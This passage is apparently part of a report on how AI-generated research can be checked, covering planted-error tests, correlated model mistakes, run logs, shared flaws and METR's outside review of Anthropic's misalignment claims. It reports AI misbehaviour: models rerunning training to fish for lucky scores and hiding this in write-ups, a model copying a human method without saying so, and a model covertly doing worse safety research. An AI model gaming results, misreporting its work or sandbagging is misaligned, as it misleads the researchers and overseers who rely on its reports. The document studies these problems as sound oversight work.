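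The graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI system had written the papers, so they may have been harsh. Two papers are also too few to estimate a failure rate. However, when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in much the same ways.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the criticisms the original authors later made. But the reviewers mixed the serious problems with many minor ones, and their criticism helped little because the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

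The research group Epoch AI tested two AI models on a task with a measurable target (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's brought no improvement.

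Both models' write-ups made the results look better than this. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. If a method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above its true average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up didn't mention its own reruns.

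Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign that their agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. One possible reason is that their agents had an open question to answer, whereas Owen and Bye gave the models a score to raise.

AI systems do much better on problems with a definite answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a leading expert up to a day. The model got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of its answers at first looked wrong because the human solutions contained errors. Any mistakes the model shared with the experts would have gone unnoticed, because the comparison can reveal an expert's mistake only when their answers differ.

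Models are much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave them 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked them to choose one from each pair. The best model matched the experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Someone guessing would have about a 4% chance of doing as well as the model, and the best of several guessers would have a higher chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one below it.

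### Rerunning and repeating the work

Others can rerun an AI-generated analysis only if someone keeps the code, the data, the software versions and the settings that control random choices. An agent can save all of these automatically, whereas SCORE could find data for only 24% of the papers it sampled. Kirgis and colleagues received a single script that reproduced all of an agent's results.

The original authors still rejected the work, since rerunning a badly chosen experiment does not improve it.

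Having a model redo some problems from the beginning is also cheap. Ten new attempts at one of the physics calculations would cost about $30, while ten experts might each need a day for the same calculation. Repeated attempts expose mistakes that the model makes occasionally, but not those it makes every time.

Claims about the physical world need new measurements, which are much slower. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) argues that AI agents have made ideas easy to produce while tests remain expensive, so the gap between the two is widening in most disciplines. It describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford looked for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two candidates himself, and Google's Co-Scientist system chose three. In tests on living human liver cells, two of the system's drugs helped, but neither of his did.

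This example comes from the company that makes the system, and five drugs are too few for a comparison between Peltz and the AI. But his experiment could have produced more convincing evidence against either of them than another model's opinion of the drugs could. The company wants governments to open up more laboratories for such tests and to invest in automated ones, which would help, although cells would still need time to grow.

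### When models share a mistake

Having a different model repeat the work is a good check only if the two models tend to make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

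*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) later reported similar results. Models that failed a question about Colombian law chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not reliably select the correct answer.

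These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, for people as well as for models, so random choice is too low a baseline. The official answer may also be wrong, as it was for several of the physics calculations, and then models that all give the right answer appear to share a mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. On one of them, all 37 gave the same answer, so the answer key may be wrong for that question.

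Suppose that two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, and that they agree on an answer. The table shows how much shared mistakes affect the chance that they are right.

| How the models' mistakes are related | Chance that the agreed answer is right |
|---|---|
| Independent, with wrong answers chosen at random | 98% |
| The second errs on 60% of the questions the first gets wrong, and they then match 60% of the time | 91% |
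| The same, but they match 87% of the time | 87% |

The first model alone would be right 80% of the time, so agreement with an independent model cuts the risk of error from 20% to 2%. If the two models share mistakes, agreement cuts the risk only to between 9% and 13%. That range assumes a 60% chance that the second model errs when the first does, and it uses matching rates close to those in the two studies.

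Shared mistakes also distort grading. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. AI reviewers' criticisms overlap for similar reasons, so a journal that receives AI-written papers has good reason to keep some human reviewers.

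### Routine tests with planted errors

Researchers have mostly run planted-error experiments as one-off studies. A journal that relied on AI reviewers could run them continuously by mixing altered papers in with real submissions. With about 320 planted errors, it could measure a detection rate of around 70% to within five percentage points. An AI review cost less than $1 at the AAAI-26 conference, so the main expense would be making realistic errors.

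The journal would also need to include sound papers. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. Both papers were bad, so the result doesn't show whether the reviewer could tell bad work from good or would have rejected any paper.

Journals would have to repeat the test for each new model and invent new errors each time, in case the old ones were in the training data. They could not assume that newer models are better checkers, given how the newer models did on *TASTE*. The tests need checking too. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI reviewed eight AI benchmarks, verified one and judged three to be flawed. The other four lacked enough information for a verdict.

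Even a good test of this kind would miss selective reporting that leaves no trace in the finished paper.

### Plans, logs and discarded runs

An AI agent can try hundreds of analyses overnight, so an equivalent of preregistration has to cover the analyses the agent discarded as well as those it planned. Someone would need to save the plan before the first run, record every run in a log the agent could not edit, and state the number of runs in the paper.

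Some records of how AI was used in research are already available. Kirgis and colleagues released the logs for one of their two papers and withheld the logs for the other because the matching human paper was still private. In the released logs, one agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Agents4Science made authors fill in a checklist on how they had used AI. Google DeepMind suggests publishing short records of the prompts and outputs that led to a paper's main insights.

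Short records would be easy to read, but they would omit the failed attempts, which readers most need to know about when results are selected for luck. A checklist would omit them too if the author doesn't know or won't say how many runs there were. Owen and Bye discovered the repeated training runs because they had the models' full transcripts.

Full logs are too long for most people to read, but another model could search them for repeated runs or unexplained changes of plan. This narrow task seems more promising than asking the model whether the research is good. But companies may refuse to publish logs that contain trade secrets, and a determined cheat could run the project in private and register only the plan that worked. Journals could make this kind of cheating harder by requiring the registered analysis to use new data.

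### One flaw in many results

A scientist who misunderstands a statistical test may spoil a dozen papers. If a popular AI model misuses the test in the same way, it could spoil thousands, and combining the studies would not help. Suppose 25 teams each make a different mistake, and the mistakes push their results up or down at random. The typical error in the average of the 25 studies is only a fifth as large as in one study. But if all 25 teams use the same model and it makes the same mistake each time, the average is as wrong as any single study.

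When papers share a flaw that came from the same AI model, finding it in one paper could help people find it in the others. This would require a public notice describing the flaw, and a record in each paper of the model version and outputs behind its results. Authors or journals could then recheck every paper that used the affected version. They should not retract all of these papers automatically, because the flaw would not affect many of the conclusions.

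Software developers already work this way when they find a fault in code that many programs share, and Lean's developers published an account of the kernel bug behind the false Collatz proof. Scientific journals, by contrast, usually issue notices for one paper at a time, and scientists often go on citing retracted papers.

The records would also fail if a model didn't disclose what it had used. Owen and Bye later gave their task to GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the human method in its training data. It based its own method on the human one without saying so. The researchers could tell partly because it had searched the code for the method's name. If the human method had turned out to be faulty, someone who read only Astra's write-up would not have known that its result was affected.

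### Outside review of a developer's claims

Outsiders often can't check the research AI companies publish about their own models, because they lack access to the models' internal records. One remedy is to let an independent group see the evidence. In October 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, that is, from acting on aims their developers did not intend.

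METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But it described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review's most useful point was that the conclusion could stop being true as the models improve, which a simple verdict of "agree" or "disagree" would have hidden.

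Access to unpublished evidence also mattered. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring.

Outside review can still leave the public unable to check the reviewer. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed some of the evidence from the public version of the report. Cotra (2026) works at METR but analyzed the findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* without having seen the full report. Readers have to trust METR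 about the missing evidence, much as Hardwig's layperson trusts an expert.

This is still much better than trusting the company alone. It would be even better if companies could not choose their reviewers or end the reviewers' access, because a reviewer who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient.

### Whether checking can keep up

In some ways, AI-generated research should be easier to check than human research. Scientists rarely back down in public, as the replies to critics in Hardwicke's sample showed. A model has no career or reputation to protect when someone asks it to find faults in its own analysis. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up their more impressive claims when experiments contradicted them. People can also keep a complete record of a model's work, repeat much of it cheaply, and test the model with planted errors as often as they like.

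But scientists also have a reason to be careful, since they may lose their careers if colleagues expose them. Training can give a model bad incentives if it rewards high scores more than sound work, and Owen and Bye think this probably explains the repeated training runs. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. Penalties such as arXiv's one-year ban can deter people from submitting AI-generated papers, as long as someone catches those who do.

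The strongest reason to expect AI systems to produce research faster than it can be checked is that some of the checking still needs people. If AI systems did nine-tenths of the work of checking a paper, the same number of people could check at most ten times as many papers. At arXiv's recent rate of growth, submissions would increase tenfold in less than seven years. After that, the share of papers checked would start to fall again, unless AI systems took over more of the work or more people checked papers.

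The optimistic case seems stronger for calculations and computer experiments. Most human papers come without usable data or code, so even a partial log of an agent's work would be an improvement, if journals and funders require it. The backlog of claims that need a clinical trial or months in a laboratory will probably grow, because AI systems can suggest drugs much faster than anyone can test them. Scientists could then test mainly the claims that people want to use, as Lewandowsky and Oberauer proposed for psychology, and label the rest as untested.
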